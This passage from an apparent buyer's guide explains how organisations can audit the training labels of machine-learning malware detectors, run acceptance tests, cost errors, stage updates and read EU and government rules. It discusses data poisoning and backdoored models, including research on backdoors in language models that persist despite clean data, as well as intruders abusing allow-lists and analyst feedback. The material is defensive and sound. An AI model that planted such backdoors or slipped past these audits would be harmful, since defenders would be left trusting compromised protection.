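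A buyer who asks how quickly a vendor corrects false alarms should also ask what the vendor changed. If a product blocks a harmless program, the vendor can settle the complaint in minutes by adding an exception for that one file, while the wrong label stays in the training set. According to *Details of False Alarms* (2026), from the independent testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, a rule that blocks a rare file today can cause a major false alarm later if the vendor doesn't fix the rule itself.

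### Reading an answer of "no errors"

Suppose the vendor replies, "We checked 10,000 of our 50 million labels and found no errors." If the vendor chose the labels at random, then by the rule of three, the error rate is below 3/10,000, or 0.03%, with 95% confidence. That still allows up to 15,000 wrong labels among the 50 million. If the reviewers recognise only 80% of the wrong labels they see, the limit rises to 18,750.

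The audit is also unlikely to detect a small attack. If an attacker had poisoned 250 of the 50 million files, the sample would have had about a 5% chance of containing one of them. For a 95% chance, the vendor would need to check about 600,000 randomly chosen files, which would take 100,000 hours at ten minutes each. A buyer can't reasonably demand that, but it shouldn't treat the smaller audit as evidence that there was no attack.

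How the vendor chose the sample matters too. If all 10,000 files came directly from software makers, the result provides almost no evidence about the labels on publicly uploaded files.

A vendor that reports a few errors may deserve more trust than one that reports none, even though twelve errors in 10,000 labels would suggest about 60,000 wrong labels in the whole set. The film reviews that Klie and colleagues studied had errors in about 2% of their labels, so a report of no errors may mean that the reviewers approve nearly everything. Knowing what share of planted errors the reviewers catch would help the buyer tell whether the labels are accurate or the reviewers are missing errors.

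### Testing the product on the buyer's own files

An acceptance test is a trial that a product must pass before the buyer puts it into use. It can't find a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test files, but it can show how the product treats the buyer's own software and whether an update has changed that. It has six steps:

1. Collect harmless files that the organisation depends on, especially programs its own staff wrote. Get each one directly from whoever made it.
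2. Collect recent malware, ideally from the organisation's own incidents, and handle it only on an isolated network. A buyer without that expertise should hire a tester.
3. Use the settings that the organisation will use in practice.
4. Send the files by the routes they would normally take, such as email, web downloads and shared folders.
5. Record each verdict and how long it took.
6. Repeat the test after each update with the same files and some new ones, and list every verdict that changed.

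Whether a product catches a malicious file can depend on how the file arrives. In *Beyond the Hype*, Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2020) sent the same 200 malicious files by five routes to a product that inspects network traffic. It caught 180 as email attachments, 145 as web downloads, and none by the other three routes, which included an internal file transfer. A buyer that tested only email would have missed those failures.

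After an update, the buyer should compare verdicts file by file, because the detection rate can stay the same even when the model has changed. Suppose the product misses 20 of 500 malicious files before an update. If it then catches 12 of those 20 but misses 12 others, it still misses 20 in total. If all 12 newly missed files belong to one malware family, the buyer should ask the vendor why.

Changes that all go in one direction are also informative. If eight files are newly missed and none newly caught, chance alone would produce that result only once in 256 tests, assuming the files are unrelated and either change is equally likely. The cause may still be an honest mistake in training. The US National Security Agency and its partner agencies (NSA, 2025) suggest that an abrupt change in a model's behaviour is more likely to mean tampering than a gradual one. For a security product this is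 a weak sign, because every ordinary update is abrupt and a well-made backdoor changes nothing the buyer measures.

The test files need protection because tampering with them would invalidate the comparison, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) points out in its guidance on AI supply chains. Many products also send samples back to the vendor for analysis, so the vendor may have seen the files by the second test. In AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026), for example, Microsoft's product was allowed to submit all samples. A product may therefore do well on the old files because the vendor has since analysed them, and only the new files in step 6 give a fair result.

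Security products can update several times a day, so few buyers could run the full test on every update. A sensible compromise is to run a short automatic test each day, mostly on important harmless programs, and the full test whenever the vendor releases a new model.

### Putting a price on mistakes

The buyer then has to decide how many missed files or false alarms it can accept. *Beyond the Hype* describes an early example of a buyer using estimated costs to decide. An organisation asked researchers from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US and several other institutions to help it choose between four commercial products. The researchers tested the products on 2,554 malicious and 982 harmless files, then estimated how much each product's mistakes would cost.

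They assumed that staff spend an hour on every alert, at about $70, and another four hours, at $280, on each real attack. Malware that nobody detects costs $2,000. If the product detects it after *t* minutes, the damage is

$2,000 × 2^(−(15/*t*)²),

which is almost nothing in the first few minutes and half the maximum after 15. An alert after 15 seconds therefore costs about $350, all of it staff time. An alert after 17 minutes costs about $1,520, so it saves only about $480 compared with missing the malware.

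The table applies these costs to a network with 125,000 files a year, 1.16% of them malicious. The totals include buying and running the product.

| Product | Malware caught | Harmless files flagged | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures, on each computer | 34% | 0% | $2.10 million |
| Machine learning, on each computer | 34% | 3.0% | $2.39 million |
| Machine learning, network, without running files | 55% | 6.4% | $2.18 million |
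| Machine learning, network, running files in a sandbox | 54% | 0.7% | $2.28 million |
| No product | 0% | 0% | $2.94 million |

The product with the lowest cost was cheapest because it raised no false alarms, even though it caught only about a third of the malware. It caught just 3.5% of the new malware that the researchers made for the test, while the other three products caught between 40% and 55%. If new malware does much more damage than old malware and makes up more than a few percent of attacks, the machine-learning products become cheaper than this one.

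False alarms also determined which product was worth adding to the signature-based one. The network product that doesn't run files would have reduced losses from malware by about $620,000 a year, but its false alarms would have cost $555,000. After paying for the product, the buyer would have saved only $22,000. The sandbox product would have reduced losses less, by about $432,000, but its false alarms would have cost only $62,000, for a net saving of $324,000.

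These figures are now useful mainly as an example of the method. Bridges and colleagues tested older products without an internet connection, and many of today's products rely on one. They also deliberately included harmless files that another detector had often misjudged, which probably raised the false-alarm rates. The $2,000 limit is far too low for a serious ransomware attack, and it makes an alert that arrives after about 28 minutes cost more than no alert. A buyer should put in its own figures and check whether the ranking changes.

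### What independent tests cover

Few buyers can collect thousands of malicious files, so published tests are a useful supplement. AV-Comparatives tested 16 business products in spring 2026. One part of the test exposed each product to 200 threats, such as malicious web addresses, and the products stopped between 95.5% and 100% of them. Another part used 1,000 recent malware samples, and protection rates ranged from 96% to 100%. AV-Comparatives' full report, *Business Security Test March-June 2026* (2026), also covers how much the products slow a computer down.

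These results don't separate the products well. With 200 threats, one extra miss lowers the score by half a percentage point, and even a product that stopped all 200 could miss up to 1.5% of such threats. Bridges and colleagues made a similar complaint about earlier commercial tests, in which nearly every product scored close to 100%. In their own test, none of the four products caught more than 55%. Some of that difference comes from the unusual files they chose, so neither result shows how a product will do on a particular buyer's network.

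The vendors also chose their own settings. CrowdStrike, for instance, turned its product's detection up to "Extra Aggressive". Some business products have all protection switched off until an administrator configures them. A buyer that uses other settings may get more misses, more false alarms or a slower computer than the published results suggest.

No product blocked common business software. But on uncommon and non-business files, the products from Elastic, ManageEngine and Trellix each raised between 31 and 65 false alarms, while five others each raised five or fewer. AV-Comparatives advises organisations that write their own software to consider these results. It can't test that software, so a buyer's acceptance test should start with the buyer's own programs.

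SE Labs, another testing laboratory, published a test of 15 vendors' products in August 2026. *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026), a summary from AMTSO, the industry's testing-standards body, describes the test's targeted attacks as using well-established techniques. Such attacks are a reasonable test of ordinary protection, but they would not include a backdoor trigger known only to one attacker. Neither laboratory's published results include where a vendor's labels come from or how many are wrong.

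### Auditing the labels that the buyer supplies

Buyers also make labels, usually without thinking of them that way. An analyst who closes an alert as a false alarm labels that file or event "benign". An allow-list, which tells the product what to let through, is a collection of such labels. Some products also learn what is normal on the buyer's network by treating all activity during a learning period as harmless.

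Wrong labels here can do as much harm as a backdoor. An intruder with a stolen analyst account can mark an alert about their own malware as a false alarm. If the allow-list exempts a whole folder, anyone who can put a file in that folder can bypass the product. If the intruder was already on the network during the learning period, the product may have learned to ignore their activity. The NSA and its partners recommend protecting user feedback as strictly as training data, since new data of either kind can change a model.

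The buyer can run most of the earlier checks on these labels, because it has the files, the labels and the people who supplied them. Suppose its analysts closed 4,000 alerts as false last year. A colleague who didn't handle them reviews 300 at random without seeing the original verdicts, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each. If all 300 verdicts were right, probably fewer than about 1% of the 4,000 were wrong, but that could still include up to 40 real attacks. The buyer should review every closed alert on its most important systems and use the random sample for the rest.

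Allow-lists are usually short enough for a buyer to check in full, starting with the broadest entries. An entry for one exact file is fairly safe, because any change to the file removes the exemption. The safety of an entry for everything signed by one software maker depends on that company's security, and the safety of an entry for a folder depends on who can write to it. The buyer should record who added each entry, when, why and when it expires, and have a second person approve the broad ones.

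Data from a learning period is harder to review because it may contain millions of events. The buyer can keep a dated copy of the product's settings and local model from before the learning started. If the buyer later discovers an intruder, it can restore that copy and restart the learning once the network is clean. It should also ask whether the product sends local labels back to the vendor, because one customer's mistake could then enter the training data for everyone.

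### Limiting the damage

A buyer that does all this may still receive a poisoned model, so it should limit how many computers one bad update reaches. It can do this with a staged update, in which a small group of computers gets the new version first. A company with 5,000 computers might update 50, wait a day, update another 500, and then do the rest.

If the new version wrongly blocks a program that 2% of computers use, a first group of 50 randomly chosen computers has only a 64% chance of including one that uses it. With 150, the chance is 95%. The company could do better with 50 if it included at least one computer that uses each important program.

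Staging mainly helps with visible mistakes such as false alarms. It won't reveal a backdoor that nobody has used yet, and it leaves most computers without the latest protection while they wait. The buyer should ask whether the vendor can deliver urgent detections immediately and hold back only new models. A buyer who stages updates may also run an older version than the one used in published tests. In the spring 2026 test, for example, Bitdefender moved its product to a "Fast ring" for updates and CrowdStrike turned on early builds.

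Rollback means returning to an earlier model after a problem appears. Some vendors use the word for something else, such as reversing the changes that malware made to a computer, so the buyer should check which kind the contract covers. An earlier model was trained on fewer examples of recent malware, and it may contain the same backdoor if the poison arrived months ago. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a register of model versions that the organisation has tested and approved. The buyer can use this register to find the version that last passed its tests. If the verdicts come from the vendor's online service, only the vendor can switch back to an earlier model.

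A second product can catch malware that a poisoned model lets through if the two products get their labels from different sources. Buying from a different brand doesn't guarantee this, because brands can share an engine. Cisco, G Data, SenseOn and VIPRE all use Bitdefender's engine alongside their own features, and Norton uses Avast's. The 16 products in the business test therefore include at most 11 separate main engines.

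The consumer test in AV-Comparatives' false-alarm report shows that related products can make the same mistakes. Bitdefender, Total Defense and VIPRE had the same four false alarms, and Avast, AVG and Norton had the same nine. Products with different engines also shared mistakes. Fifteen of the 20 products flagged part of a harmless software package called Thinkgrinder. The files may look suspicious, or some vendors may have copied others. AV-Comparatives says it increasingly sees vendors defend a false alarm by pointing out that other products flag the file too.

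A buyer can best judge whether products are independent by comparing what each one misses in the buyer's own test. In the experiment by Bridges and colleagues, the two products that ran on each computer each caught 34% of the malware alone, and together they caught 57%. Either one combined with a network product caught 60% or 61%, but all four products together caught only 67%. All four missed all 199 files that were valid as two file types at once, such as a picture that was also a program. More products of the same kind would probably not have caught them.

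Two products can also interfere with each other on one computer, and their false alarms add up. The buyer can use the second product to scan email or network traffic instead, or set it to raise alerts without blocking anything. Using only alerts avoids extra disruption, but someone has to read them before the malware does damage.

### What governments advise

Most official texts on this subject are advisory. In May 2025, the NSA published joint guidance from six agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It advises organisations to consider requiring data and model providers to formally certify that their systems are free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a weak promise, because a vendor that has never looked for poison can sign it truthfully. The agencies also say that providers should ideally describe their filtering methods and supply evidence such as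 test results, which would be much more useful to a buyer.

The agencies' suggestion to add clean data so that a model forgets a small number of poisoned examples now needs qualifying. Souly and colleagues found that their backdoors worked just as well with over 20 times as much clean text, and Clarke and colleagues found cases in which clean data made the poisoning worse.

Agencies in seven other countries support the Australian guidance, which dates from October 2025 and was updated in March 2026. It lists questions for buyers to ask vendors, including "How do you ensure your training data has not been maliciously tampered with?" It also recommends an AI bill of materials, a document that lists a model's components and training-data sources, and suggests that contracts could grant audit rights. It doesn't specify a label audit, an acceptable error rate or a test of reviewers, so buyers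 would have to add those themselves.

In the US, NIST is still drafting its guidance. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January 2026, proposes security measures, including tracing where components come from and having developers test their systems. Its two worked examples are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants. NIST planned a public draft by mid-2026 and final versions in 2027. As of 20 October 2026, when the project was renamed under an executive order, its page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed nothing later than the outline.

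A related guide, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework to AI. It is also a draft, and NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

The UK's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, from January 2025, is voluntary as well. Developers who follow it document the sources of their training data and share documentation with the organisations that run their systems. ETSI, a European standards body, published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025, TS 104 223, and later a European standard, EN 304 223. A buyer can make either ETSI document binding on a vendor by writing it into the contract.

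### What the law requires

The main binding rules come from the EU, and none of them expressly gives a buyer access to a vendor's label audits.

| EU law | Dates as adopted | Bearing on a security product |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Applies from 17 January 2025 | Gives financial firms audit rights over some technology suppliers |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties from 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Sets security requirements for software, including antivirus products |
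| AI Act | Most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 | Requires measures against data poisoning in high-risk systems |

Of the three, only the AI Act names data poisoning, but its duty probably doesn't cover an ordinary malware detector. The duty applies to high-risk systems. A detector would most likely qualify as one by being a safety component of critical infrastructure, but the Act's introduction says that components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as such.

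The Cyber Resilience Act covers antivirus software. Vendors must handle vulnerabilities, report any that attackers are exploiting, and prepare a list of software components. They don't have to give customers that list or describe training labels in it.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act comes closest to what a buyer needs. It requires a bank or insurer to have contractual rights to inspect and audit any supplier whose technology service supports a critical or important function. A security product could fall under this rule, but the Act doesn't mention training data, so a vendor could argue that its labels are outside the scope of an audit.

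A buyer with enough bargaining power could use its contract to require the vendor to report its audit figures every year, tell customers promptly about any poisoning it finds, and keep earlier models available. The contract could also let an independent auditor examine a random sample of labels on the vendor's premises, so that the buyer would not receive other customers' files. An audit of 300 labels would take about 50 hours, and the buyer would know that the vendor had not chosen the sample.
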